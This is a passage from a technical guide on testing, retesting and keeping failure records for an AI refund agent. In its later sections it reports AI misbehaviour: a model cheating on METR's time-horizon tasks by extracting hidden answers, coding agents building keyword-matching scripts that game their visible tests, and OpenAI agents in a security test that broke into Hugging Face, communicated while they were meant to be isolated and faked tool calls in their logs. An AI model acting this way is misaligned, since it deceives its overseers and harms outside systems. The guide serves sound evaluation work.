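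| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At maximum reasoning effort, switching harnesses changed the model's score by 36 points. The model scored higher in the Provider Adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The effect of reasoning effort also depended on the harness, so a tester who knew the scores from one harness could not have predicted the scores from the other.

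ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under the same conditions and the Provider Adapter to measure what a model can do with its maker's own tools. Comparing scores across the two causes confusion. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had scored on the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a threefold gain for GPT-5.6 Sol from keeping its reasoning and condensing its conversations.

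The evidence from a test therefore belongs to a whole configuration, meaning the model version, reasoning effort, prompts, harness, tools and memory together.

### Fresh sessions and long ones

Tests that start every trial in a new conversation leave out much of real use. One of the 2026 Claude Code faults affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so even thousands of trials in fresh sessions would have missed it. According to Anthropic's account, quoted in Willison (2026), the company had meant to clear old reasoning once when a user returned, but the system cleared it on every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful.

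Long conversations can also make a working system less reliable. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban, Hayashi and colleagues gave 15 models the same tasks in one complete message or in pieces over several turns. Average performance was 39% lower when the tasks came in pieces. The models' best runs got only slightly worse, but the gap between good and bad runs roughly doubled. Most of the loss disappeared when the researchers put all the pieces into one message, so the wording of the pieces was not the main cause. Newer models may do better, but the experiment is easy to repeat on them.

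The shop can place the same refund request at the first, tenth and thirtieth message of a conversation. It should compare the success rates across positions, still counting each conversation as one trial. Some of these conversations should include a long pause.

Memory that lasts between sessions needs a separate test because it keeps changing after testing ends. An agent that started with an empty memory in March may hold thousands of notes by June, including one that gives the old refund deadline. The shop can save copies of the memory at different times and run the same tasks with each copy and with an empty memory. If the agent fails only with the later copies, the notes are probably the cause.

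### How much evidence survives an update?

Reliability growth models use a system's history of failures and repairs to estimate the failure rate of its latest version. Some early models assumed that every repair removes a fault and makes the program better. In 1973, Bev Littlewood and John Verrall published a model that allows a repair to make the program worse.

Their model treats each repair as creating a new program with an unknown failure rate. The rate for version i follows a gamma distribution, which covers only positive numbers, with shape α and a second parameter ψ(i) that grows with each repair. The average rate is α/ψ(i), so later versions tend to fail less often. Engineers estimate α and ψ from the running times between past failures.

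Suppose α is 3 and ψ(i) is 100i, counted in trials. The expected failure rate is then 0.75% for the fourth version and 0.60% for the fifth. But the two rates vary so much around these averages that the fifth version still has about a 40% chance of being worse than the fourth.

The prediction also depends on the next change resembling the earlier ones. A record of small corrections to the refund agent's instructions is weak evidence about the effect of replacing its model. Even a run of good updates gives limited assurance about the next one, as with Littlewood and Strigini's eight successful projects.

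Safety engineers call a claim based on past operation a "proven in use" argument. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, accepts such arguments for a specific configuration of a component, used in conditions similar to those of its past operation, with records good enough to show how often it failed. An AI system's past record no longer meets these requirements if a new model changes the configuration or a new kind of customer changes the conditions of use.

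A system's track record can stop being good evidence when its operating conditions change, even if its software stays the same. The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched in 1996, reused guidance software that had worked on Ariane 4. The new rocket gained horizontal speed faster, so a value grew too large for the program to store, and the rocket veered off course and broke up within about 40 seconds of launch.

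Discarding all the old evidence after every update would be too strict, though. Suppose the agent has a long record without failures, and the manager is 90% sure that an update did not affect refunds. If the only fault she fears would make half of all refunds fail, five clean trials of the new version reduce her 10% doubt to about 0.3%. If she fears a fault that affects one refund in 100, the same five trials leave her doubt at almost 10%, and she needs about 240 clean trials to reduce it to 1%.

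A short test after an update can therefore rule out serious damage but not a small increase in failures. The manager also needs evidence for her 90% confidence, such as a list of exactly what changed. If the provider has replaced the model and explained little, she has no good reason to be 90% sure, and the new version needs its own full set of trials.

### A retesting schedule

Suppose the agent succeeded 95% of the time in March and the shop wants to notice if this falls to 90%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall, using the usual 5% significance level. If every trial uses a separate task, the number of trials needed on each date is:

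n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.10) / 0.05² ≈ 430

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The brackets in the middle contain the sum of the variances of a single trial on the two dates, and 0.05 is the size of the fall. With only 100 trials on each date, the shop would detect the fall about 27% of the time. To detect a fall of one point, from 95% to 94%, it would need about 8,100 trials on each date.

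Using the same tasks, called anchors, on both dates reduces the number of trials needed. If half of the variation comes from differences between tasks, about 215 trials on each date are enough. Anchors only show whether the agent's performance on those tasks has changed. To detect whether customers have started asking for something new, the shop also needs tasks drawn at random from recent requests.

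A schedule for the refund agent could look like this:

| When | What the shop runs |
|---|---|
| Every day | Five simple choice questions, 50 times each, and about 15 refund trials at different hours |
| Every month | A comparison of that month's refund trials, half anchors and half fresh tasks, with the first month's |
| Every three months | Refund requests late in long conversations and with older copies of the memory |
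| Before it releases any change | A full test of the new configuration |
| After an alarm | A second test with new trials |

Fifteen trials a day come to about 450 a month. Spreading them over different hours and separate sessions makes the shop more likely to encounter a fault that affects only some servers. The anchor half is just large enough to detect a five-point fall under the assumption above, but the fresh half would reliably detect only falls of about 7.5 points or more.

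Comparing the two halves helps locate a problem. If the success rate falls on both, the agent or one of its tools has probably changed. If it falls only on the fresh tasks, customers may be asking harder questions, or the shop may have tuned its agent to the anchors. If it falls only on the anchors, their expected answers may be out of date, for example because the refund policy has changed.

The shop should compare each month's results with the first month's, not just with the previous month's. An agent that loses half a point a month will never show a noticeable monthly fall, but it will be five points worse after ten months.

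Frequent testing also produces false alarms. At the 5% level, the daily choice questions would raise one about every three weeks even if nothing changed. The shop could use a 0.1% level instead, which would reduce this to about one every three years. The monthly comparison has up to a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Requiring a second test to confirm each alarm cuts this to about 3%, but it also cuts the chance of detecting a real five-point fall in a given month from 80% to 64%. If the agent handles large payments, the shop may prefer to restrict it as soon as the first alarm occurs and lift the restrictions if the second test finds nothing.

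## What do known edge cases and past failures add?

Suppose a customer sends the shop a long message about two orders, one that arrived intact and one that arrived broken, and the agent refunds the intact one. This request is an edge case, an unusual or difficult input on which a system has failed or is likely to fail. The shop's random samples may not include another for months. If the shop turns the failure into a regression test, it can rerun the case after every change to see whether the failure has returned.

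### Turning a failure into a test

Anthropic advises developers to start with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, and to look for those failures in the bug tracker and support queue. *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (Mullen and Gunderman, 2026), a guide by two Google engineers, suggests starting with a single recent mistake.

The tester first reproduces the failure by restoring the database, the agent's memory and the conversation from the record of the failed trial, then running the same version of the agent many times. *SWE-Residual* (2026) did something similar with 198 failed attempts at programming and terminal tasks. It rebuilt the files and software as each agent had left them when it submitted its work as complete, and kept only the cases that still failed the original checks.

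She then shortens the message to find which part causes the failure. Delta debugging automates this. According to *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026), Zeller and Hildebrandt introduced its standard algorithm, ddmin. The algorithm divides the input into parts, tests each part alone and the input without that part, and stops when removing any remaining part makes the failure disappear. *DDOR* (2026) uses delta debugging to find the smallest part of a harmless prompt that makes a model refuse to answer.

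After every cut, the algorithm tests whether the input still fails. If the agent fails on the full message only 5% of the time, one pass on a shortened message is almost no evidence that the cut removed the cause, and the tester may need dozens of trials for each cut. Shortening can also replace one fault with another. *SEDCoT* (2026) gives the example of a program that crashes on the input "abc" and, through a separate fault, on "ab". A tool that checks only for a crash will reduce "abc" to "ab" and lose the original fault. The tester should therefore check that the agent still fails in the same way, and keep the full message as a second test.

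Suppose a test uses the message "12345 was fine but 12346 came broken. Please refund it." The expected result is one refund for order 12346 and none for 12345. Anthropic recommends writing a reference solution, a known correct result that passes every grader, to prove that the task is possible. If an agent fails every one of many trials, the task is more likely to be broken than the agent. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the benchmark CORE-Bench, where one grader rejected 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991…. After Anthropic fixed faults like this and used a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%.

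One message is easy to fit by accident, so the tester also needs close variants. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, adapted behavioural testing from software engineering, where testers check what a program does without looking inside it. Their method, CheckList, has three types of test:

| Type of test | What the tester does | Refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | Writes simple examples of one ability | Use the shortened message above |
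| Invariance | Makes a change that should not affect the result | Mention the broken order first |
| Directional expectation | Makes a change that should affect the result in a known way | Say that 12345 came broken, so the refund should go to that order |

Templates with blanks for the order numbers, the damage and the wording can produce hundreds of variants. Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 people two hours to test a model that detects duplicate questions. Those working unaided found an average of 2.2 bugs that they rated significant. Those given a list of abilities to test found 5.5, and those also given templates found 6.2. The templates raised the number of examples per test from 5 to 198, but most of the extra bugs came from having the list.

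### Has the repair worked?

The shop adds a line to the agent's instructions telling it to check which order the customer means. The shop then reruns the case 20 times, and the agent passes every time. If the agent failed 5% of the time before the change and the new line did nothing, the agent would still have a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of passing all 20 reruns. The shop needs 59 clean reruns to bring that chance below 5%.

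| Failure rate before the repair | Chance of 20 clean reruns with no repair | Clean reruns needed to bring the chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | About one in a million | 5 |
| 20% | 1.2% | 14 |
| 10% | 12% | 29 |
| 5% | 36% | 59 |
| 1% | 82% | 299 |

The calculation depends on the earlier failure rate, so the tester has to estimate it before anyone changes the agent. She should leave out the April failure, because she picked this case for having failed. Suppose the old version fails in 5 of 100 trials. Its true failure rate could still be as low as 2%, and at that rate an unrepaired agent would pass 59 reruns in a row about 30% of the time.

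She can allow for this by comparing the two sets of trials. If the repair did nothing, the five failures were as likely to fall in any trial after the change as in any trial before it. With 81 clean reruns, the chance that all five would fall among the first 100 trials is 4.9%. She therefore needs 81 clean reruns rather than 59.

Even 59 clean reruns show only that the agent now fails on this case less than 5% of the time. To show that the repair cut the failure rate to 0.5%, the shop would need 598 clean reruns. It can avoid some of this work by fixing the software instead of the agent's instructions. If the payment tool cannot run until the customer has confirmed the order number, a few ordinary software tests can check that rule. A new line in the instructions only makes the failure less likely, so the shop still has to rerun the case to measure how much less likely.

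### Rerunning the tests after each change

The same arithmetic applies to regression tests, which check whether an old failure has returned. If the fault comes back at its old rate of 5%, one rerun has a 5% chance of exposing it, and it takes 59 reruns to reach a 95% chance. If the shortened message makes the faulty agent fail half the time, five reruns are enough. A version of the case that fails more often therefore needs fewer reruns, provided that it fails for the same reason.

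Even an agent that works well will sometimes fail these tests. If a shop has 50 cases and its agent passes each one 99% of the time, about 40% of full runs will include at least one failure. Mullen and Gunderman advise against blocking a change because of one failed run and prefer to track pass rates across larger batches. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) adds a third verdict, "inconclusive", for cases with too few trials to tell a real decline from chance. The shop could rerun only those cases.

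Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a ten-point drop takes about 100 trials per case, or 5,000 trials for 50 cases. At his figure of $5 to $15 for a complex agent run, those would cost $25,000 to $75,000. But his own experiments cost $227 for 7,605 trials, or about three cents each. At that price, 5,000 trials would cost about $150.

### Why the pass rate on edge cases can mislead

The shop collected its edge cases for their difficulty, so if the agent passes 70% of them, that doesn't mean it fails 30% of customers. The pass rate depends on which failures people noticed and thought worth keeping.

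Ribeiro and colleagues found that BERT, an early language model trained to judge whether a sentence was positive or negative, did much worse on constructed examples than on natural ones. It failed 74% of constructed tests such as "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great," but was right on 91.5% of the sentences in a standard test set that contained some form of negation. They concluded that accuracy on the standard set can be misleading, since it hid this weakness. The 74% would be equally misleading as an estimate of how often BERT fails on ordinary sentences, because few of them put an irrelevant phrase between the negation and the word it negates.

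Passing every test built from past failures can show that known faults have not returned, but the system may still have many unknown ones. Microsoft's team for a commercial sentiment model had gone through many rounds of finding bugs, fixing them and adding new examples to its tests. In a CheckList session of about five hours, the team still found many bugs it hadn't known about.

To estimate the failure rate in use, the shop needs to know how common each type of request is, which engineers call the operational profile. Suppose the logs show that 2% of requests mention two orders. The shop draws 40 of these at random and the agent fails 12, or 30%. It also draws 200 of the other requests and the agent fails 2, or 1%. Weighting each failure rate by its share of requests gives:

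0.02 × 30% + 0.98 × 1% = 1.58%

Adding up the trials gives 14 failures in 240, or 5.8%, which overstates the overall failure rate because the shop deliberately tested far more two-order requests than customers send. The extra tests are still worthwhile because a random sample of 240 requests would contain only about five with two orders, too few to show that the agent fails on nearly a third of them. The shop needs to update the weights when the mix of requests changes. If two-order requests doubled to 4% during the holidays, the overall failure rate would rise to about 2.2%.

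The 40 requests must be a random sample of two-order requests. Past failures would be harder than a random sample, and a 2% weight would not correct for that. The shop can report past failures as a list of known faults, with the number of clean trials for each.

### Agents tuned to their tests

A regression test loses value once developers use it to improve the agent. Mullen and Gunderman describe a loop in which a model rewrites its own instructions until a failing test passes, while the other tests check for new failures. If a case passes 20% of the time by luck, a loop that stops at the first pass will stop after five attempts on average, even if none of the rewrites helped. A rewrite that does help may work only for the wording in the test.

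Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSWE*, measured how large this problem can become. They gave coding agents two example cases and written requirements for a new agent, such as one that translates scientific papers or analyses a database. The coding agent could submit its work up to ten times and see its score on the examples. Wang and colleagues then froze the finished agent and ran it on six hidden cases.

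Five models each built ten agents in this way. Eleven of the 50 attempts ended with a score of at least 90 out of 100 on the examples, but those agents averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases. One of them, a database agent built by Qwen3.6, was a 2,073-line script that looked for phrases from the two examples and ran queries written for them. Its score on the examples peaked at 99, but it failed all six hidden cases, five of them within a hundredth of a second because it didn't recognise the request.

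Of the 270 hidden runs of finished agents that Wang and colleagues could trace, 157 (58%) crashed, ran out of time or produced nothing valid, and so scored zero. Judging from the overall scores, the other 113 runs averaged about 27. That average covers nearly all the agents, not just the eleven with high example scores, but it suggests that crashes explain only part of the gap. Crashes can also result from fitting only the examples, as happened with Qwen3.6's script.

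Wang and colleagues also had another model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, build all ten agents, with 25 minutes for each case instead of ten. The average score was 70.3 on the examples and 31.5 on the hidden cases. A third of the hidden runs gave no valid result, so the valid ones must have averaged about 47. If every run on the examples was valid, failed runs account for about 16 of the 39 points between the two scores, and the other 23 come from lower scores on the valid hidden runs.

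The agents did worse on the hidden cases partly because Wang and colleagues designed those cases to test requirements that the two examples left out. An agent could therefore do badly on them without having been fitted to the examples. The researchers also built most agents only once and used a model to grade the results.

Another part of the study, in which coding agents improved existing agents, gives cleaner evidence. The visible and hidden tasks came from the same pool, with 10 to 50 visible tasks for each agent. Across 25 attempts, the average score rose 13.1 points on the visible tasks but only 1.8 on the hidden ones. Luck may explain part of this difference, because the researchers kept whichever version scored highest on the visible tasks. But the researchers also found changes fitted to those tasks in 14 of the 25 attempts.

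In one case, DeepSeek-V4-Flash added instructions for particular types of office task and used keywords to choose between them. Its average on the visible tasks rose from 72.8 to 76.5, but its score fell from 97 to 0 on summarising a meeting and from 99 to 5 on a spreadsheet task. On the hidden tasks, the new version scored 40.6, compared with 55.8 for the original. A team that looked only at the visible average would have released the worse agent. Comparing the results task by task would have shown that the new version failed at tasks the original did well.

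### Hidden cases and fresh variants

Adding more visible examples is not a reliable remedy. Wang and colleagues varied the number of examples for two kinds of agent. Going from none to two raised the hidden scores by 34 and 29 points, but going from two to four left one score about the same and lowered the other from 33.5 to 15.2. Each condition had only three attempts, so the drop may be chance, but there was no sign of further improvement.

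The shop can instead hide some cases from the people and software that tune the agent. It shouldn't hide a serious failure, because developers need to see a fault to repair it. They could work on the April message while a tester keeps variants of it hidden. If the repaired agent passes the original but fails the variants, the repair was too narrow.

Hidden cases become less reliable as a test if the shop uses them to choose between versions, because a version can score highest by luck. If 20 versions of the agent each have an 80% success rate, the highest score on 50 hidden cases will average about 90%. The shop should run the hidden cases only before a release, and retest the chosen version on unused cases. Hiding cases also doesn't stop a model from detecting that it is being tested.

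Writing fresh variants for each test makes memorised answers useless, and Google's Humanity's First Exam also uses slight variations of its questions. If the agent passes 98% of the old cases but only 80% of equally difficult new ones, someone has probably tuned it to the old ones. Developers can also tune the agent to a template if every new message follows it, so the variants should differ in structure too, for example by spreading the two orders over several messages or by attaching a photo of the damage.

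Asking the developer to write its own variants has had less effect. Wang and colleagues told a coding agent to create structurally different cases and test its work on them. The average hidden score rose from 39 to 49 for the translation agents, which is within the normal variation between attempts. It rose from 30 to 31 for agents that make presentations.

### When to retire a case

A case that always passes no longer helps developers improve the agent, but it can still show that an old fault has returned. Anthropic moves such cases from the tests that measure progress to a regression set, where the agent should pass nearly all of them. El Filali and Bedar make a similar distinction and recommend that models initially score between 0.1% and 10% on new benchmarks meant to rank them.

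Removing a case entirely is riskier. An agent that still fails a case 5% of the time has a 54% chance of passing it in all twelve monthly runs, so a year without failures may only mean that the shop tested too little. A repaired fault can also return when the provider replaces the model. The shop should correct or remove a case at once if its expected result is out of date. It can also merge cases that test the same thing.

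For other cases, the decision depends on what the tests cost. Suppose the shop receives 2,000 two-order requests a year. If the old fault returned, affected 5% of them and went unnoticed all year, the agent would pay about 100 wrong refunds of $80 each, or $8,000. If the shop estimates a 10% chance of this, the expected loss is $800. Running the case 59 times a month costs about $21 a year at three cents a trial, but $3,540 at $5 a trial. At the higher price, the shop could use the shortened message that makes the faulty agent fail half the time. Five trials a month would then be just as likely to catch the fault and would cost $300 a year.

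## Which failures should be recorded, and how should the records be kept?

A tester runs the refund agent ten times and it succeeds in eight trials. In the other two, the order database times out and the agent tells the customer that the order doesn't exist. The tester calls these "infrastructure errors", drops them and reports eight successes in eight trials. This raises the 95% lower confidence bound on the success rate from 49% to 69%, although the agent hasn't changed.

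She may be right that the database was at fault. But it will also time out for real customers, and a better agent would have tried again. Someone who reads "8 out of 8" can't take this into account, because the report left two trials out of the total.

### Counting every trial

The shop can avoid this problem by having its test software give each trial a number and log that number before the agent receives the first message. The software adds the result when the trial ends. If a trial crashes, or a tester stops it because it is going badly, its number stays in the log without a result.

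A tester can reasonably exclude some trials, such as those interrupted by a power cut at the test server, because the power cut has nothing to do with the agent. The tester should write the exclusion rule before the first trial, and the rule shouldn't depend on how a trial ended. The rule must also fit the claim being tested. If the claim is about real customers and the real database sometimes times out, trials with timeouts should be counted.

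The tester also has to apply the rule for excluding trials to successes. Suppose the database times out in 20 of 100 trials, and the agent succeeds in ten of those and in 72 of the other 80. Its success rate is 82% over all the trials and 90% over the trials without a timeout. If the tester looks for timeouts only among the failures and drops those ten trials, she will report 82 successes in 90 trials, or 91%, which is higher than either rate. Similarly, if she checks the grader's verdicts only on failures, her corrections can only raise the success rate.

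When trials are missing and their outcomes are unknown, the tester can count them all as failures, then all as successes, and report both results. In Khanal and colleagues' study of task length, 368 planned trials were missing, which could change the overall average by only about 1.5 points. But if all 368 came from one of the ten models, they would make up 15% of that model's trials. Testers should therefore report missing trials separately for each system.

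### Trials in which the agent cheated

How evaluators count some trials can change a result much more than this. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

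| How METR counted trials with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the trials with cheating left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, so the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

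How to count cheating depends on the claim being made. Someone who wants to rely on the model should count cheating as failure, because the model didn't do the job as asked. As a measure of what the model is capable of, though, 11.3 hours may be too low, since the model might have been able to solve some of the tasks it cheated on honestly. METR adopted its usual rule before it had this result, so it didn't choose the rule to suit this model. All three estimates count undetected cheating as success. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

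### Results that nobody published

A developer can also leave out entire tests. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by visitors' votes between two anonymous answers to the same question. The site let companies test several unreleased versions of a model and publish a score only for the one they released. The researchers counted 27 private versions that Meta tested between January and March 2025, shortly before releasing Llama 4, and ten that Google tested in the same period.

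Choosing the highest of several uncertain scores tends to overstate how good a model is. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, each with a margin of error of about 21 points, and four other models ranked between them. If those are 95% margins, the higher of two identical copies will score about 6 points too high on average, and the highest of 27 will score more than 20 points too high.

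Arena, which operates the site, replied that the gap between the two copies was within the expected noise. It also objected to a simulation in which private testing raised a score by 100 points, because the researchers had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily. Arena put the real gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and said this gain shrinks to zero as new votes come in. It added that any company could test privately and that its policy had been public since March 2024.

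The simulation is weak evidence for the size of the effect, because the paper gives a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Several of its authors disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. New votes will correct a lucky score, as Arena says, but they don't show how the other 26 versions did. Willison criticised Arena's first response for not addressing this, since the unpublished scores would help people judge how well each company builds models.

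Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allows companies to test several unreleased versions and receive the results privately. If a company then releases one of them, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. For models that are already public, Arena finishes every test it starts and publishes the score. Singh and colleagues wanted a similar rule for private versions, with every score published permanently. A shop buying an agent can ask the vendor how many versions it tested and request all the results.

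### What a failure record should contain

Every trial needs a line in the log, but a full failure record takes time to write and read. The shop could write one for each failure that affects a customer, each failed regression test and each new kind of failure in a larger test. It should also record near misses. If the agent tries to pay the wrong customer and the payment tool rejects the request, the database ends up correct and the trial may pass. The same mistake would cost money if the shop later relaxed the tool's checks.

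Here is a record of the April failure, in which the agent refunded the intact order instead of the broken one:

| Field | Entry | Reason for keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| Number, date and source | F-031, 14 April, 10:42, a real customer | To find other failures from the same period and count how many requests the agent handled |
| Transcript | All messages, tool calls and tool results, with times | To find the step at which the agent went wrong |
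| Versions | Model of 2 March, harness 2.3, system prompt 17, refund tool 5 | To identify the exact agent that failed |
| Settings | Usual temperature and reasoning effort, memory on | To repeat the trial under the same conditions |
| Starting state | Copies of both orders, the agent's memory and the refund policy | To give the agent the same information again |
| Expected and actual result | Expected $80 for order 12346, actual $60 for order 12345 | To let others check the verdict |
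| Verdict | Fail, by a staff member after a complaint. The automatic check had passed it | To correct the grader as well as the agent |
| Severity | Moderate. The customer waited two days for the right refund | To decide which failures to repair first |
| Cause | Probable: the agent uses the first order number in the message | To guide the repair |
| Repair | System prompt 18 tells the agent to check which order the customer means | To know what to undo if the repair causes other failures |
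| Retest | 5 failures in 100 trials before the repair, 0 in 81 after it | To show how strong the evidence for the repair is |
| Status | Closed on 24 April | To show whether anyone still has to act |

The transcript has to include what the tools returned, because different mistakes can lead to the same message to the customer. For example, an agent may report that an order is missing after a timeout or after typing the wrong order number.

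Recording only whether an agent passed or failed a task also leaves out useful detail. In the Thinkingbox tests, Li and colleagues gave each task several checks, and the agent had to pass all of them. If the shop keeps the result of every check, it can tell an agent that refunded the wrong order from one that refunded both orders.

The cause is the field most likely to contain a guess. The tester wrote "probable" because they also ran the message 100 times with the broken order mentioned first, and the agent never failed. If sentence order made no difference, all five failures would fall in the original 100 trials about 3% of the time. Asking the agent why it made the mistake would be much weaker evidence, because the model would generate a plausible explanation the same way it generates any other text.

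The retest field records counts because "fixed and tested" alone wouldn't show how much doubt remains. Anyone who reopens the case can calculate from the 81 clean trials that the agent may still fail on this message up to 3.6% of the time, at 95% confidence.

### Failure reporting, analysis and corrective action

Engineers act on such records through a standard procedure called a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system (FRACAS). The US Department of Defense published a military standard for it in 1985. Whoever sees a failure reports it on a common form, and an engineer confirms that it happened and looks for the cause. A named person then makes the repair, and someone retests the system. The case stays open until a review board, which includes people other than the repairer, accepts the evidence that the repair worked.

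Engineers call this a closed loop because the retest results go back to the people who handled the original report. The loop breaks if a team makes repairs but never checks them, or collects reports that nobody reads.

Failures are harder to confirm in a language model agent than in a machine. An agent that fails 5% of the time will pass ten reruns in a row about 60% of the time, so ten clean reruns are a weaker reason to doubt the report than they would be with a machine. The people keeping the records shouldn't close a case as "not reproduced" on that basis, especially if the transcript clearly shows the failure.

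The review board also looks for patterns across cases. Suppose six customers have received refunds for the wrong order, and each time the shop has added a line to the agent's instructions. The six cases may have the same cause, such as a tool that lists orders without their contents. If so, fixing the tool would do more good than adding another instruction.

The shop can't investigate some causes itself because it can't examine its provider's training. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators of serious AI incidents to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned countermeasures would address that cause. The shop can send the provider the failure record, restrict what the agent may do and keep the case open.

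### What outsiders learned from one set of logs

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI studying the logs. They had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the models' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

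The researchers matched the messages to the transcripts to trace which agents had written and read them. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated when they should have been isolated from one another, and that about 700 of these joined the attack. They concluded from the agents' reasoning that the main aim seemed to be learning how the test's scoring program worked, not stealing the answers. The test scores alone could not have supported any of these findings.

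The choice of transcripts mattered too. OpenAI first provided about 285, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. A set chosen that way can't show how many agents exchanged messages without joining the intrusion. After METR pointed out that the data was incomplete, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts that mentioned the main message board, and METR significantly expanded and revised its report.

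METR also checked how complete the logs were by taking a random sample of 100 messages and looking in the logs for the action that had produced each one. It estimated that the logs covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. The shop could do the same by drawing 100 refunds at random from its payment system and looking for each one in the agent's transcripts. If it finds all 100, the rule of three implies that at most about 3% of refunds lack a transcript.

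Gaps in the logs limited the investigation. The logs gave no times for individual actions, so the researchers reconstructed the times and checked them against exact times for 20 tool calls. Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model, so nobody could run it again to test an explanation. The transcripts were also too long for the three researchers to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents, using about $400,000 of computing credits. They didn't notice some of those agents' errors for some time.

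OpenAI set the period that the investigation covered and could remove confidential information from the report. METR says that the report notes any removal that was important to the conclusions.

### Storing the records

An agent shouldn't be able to write or change its own log. METR estimates that at least 7% of the transcripts contained faked tool calls, in which the agent ran a different command from the one shown in the transcript. Every successful fake the researchers found was a small experiment, but they could not rule out better-hidden ones.

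Append-only storage accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone change or delete old ones. Each entry can also include a hash of the previous entry, a short code calculated from that entry's text. If someone alters the earlier entry, its hash no longer matches the recorded one. When a staff member decides that the grader made a mistake, she adds a correction and her reason, and the original verdict stays in place.

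This protects an entry only after the software has written it. It would not have prevented the faked tool calls, because those entries were false from the start. The shop therefore needs a second log from a system that the agent doesn't control, such as the payment system.

Each record should link to the versions of the agent, task and grader that it describes. The shop can save its own prompts and software, but the provider may withdraw the model. After that, nobody can rerun the trial, and the transcript is the best remaining evidence. The links also show which closed cases need retesting. F-031 was closed based on 81 trials with one model, so the shop should retest it when that model changes. If the failure returns, the shop should reopen the old case instead of starting a new one, so the next engineer knows the first repair didn't last.

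The rarer the failure the shop wants to study, the longer it needs to keep ordinary transcripts. Suppose the agent handles 100,000 requests a year and a fault affects one in 50,000, or about two a year. Engineers will often need at least two examples to see what the failures have in common. The chance of having at least two on file at any given time is about 1% if the shop keeps transcripts for one month, 26% for six months and 91% for two years.

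At 50 kilobytes per transcript, two years of requests would take up about 10 gigabytes, which is cheap to store. The contents of the transcripts are a greater concern than the storage.

### Privacy, security and legal exposure

Refund transcripts contain names, addresses and sometimes photographs of people's homes. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation doesn't allow organisations to keep personal data in identifiable form for longer than they need it. The 2026 amendment to the EU's AI Act has a stricter rule for sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, that a developer uses to find and correct bias in an AI system. The developer must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.

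The shop can reduce the conflict by keeping full transcripts for a limited time and failure records for longer. Before the transcript for F-031 expires, a tester can replace the customer's details with invented ones and turn it into a regression test. She should run the test on the old agent to check that the agent still fails at about the same rate, since even a different name or order number could change the result.

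Logs can also help attackers. A transcript may contain passwords, or a message that tricks the agent into paying false claims. The shop should remove passwords before storage and limit who can read the rest. A developer with a dangerous model may have to choose between securing it and studying it further. OpenAI encrypted the model involved in the Hugging Face incident, which preserved it but prevented researchers from testing it.

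Companies have a legal reason to record less, because a record showing that a company already knew about a fault could help a customer who sues. But a company without records can't show that it acted on the fault, and courts may penalise a company that destroys evidence after a dispute begins. Publication creates similar pressure. METR acknowledges that concern about discouraging developers from inviting outside investigators affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, although it stands by its conclusions.

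### Legal duties to log and report

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies most of its logging duties to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed many of these duties. Holistic AI's *Article 113* lists the revised dates. California and New York have separate laws for developers of frontier models, the most heavily trained general-purpose models.

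| Duty | Who has it | Date it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Build systems that log events automatically (Article 12) | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, 2 August 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices |
| Keep those logs for at least six months (Articles 19 and 26) | Providers and organisations that use the systems | The same two dates |
| Keep technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market (Article 18) | Providers of high-risk systems | The same two dates |
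| Report serious incidents (Article 73) | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 August 2026, with little effect until the two dates above |
| Document and report serious incidents (Article 55) | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 |
| Report critical safety incidents (California) | Developers of frontier models | 1 January 2026 |
| Report safety incidents (New York) | Developers of frontier models | 1 January 2027 |

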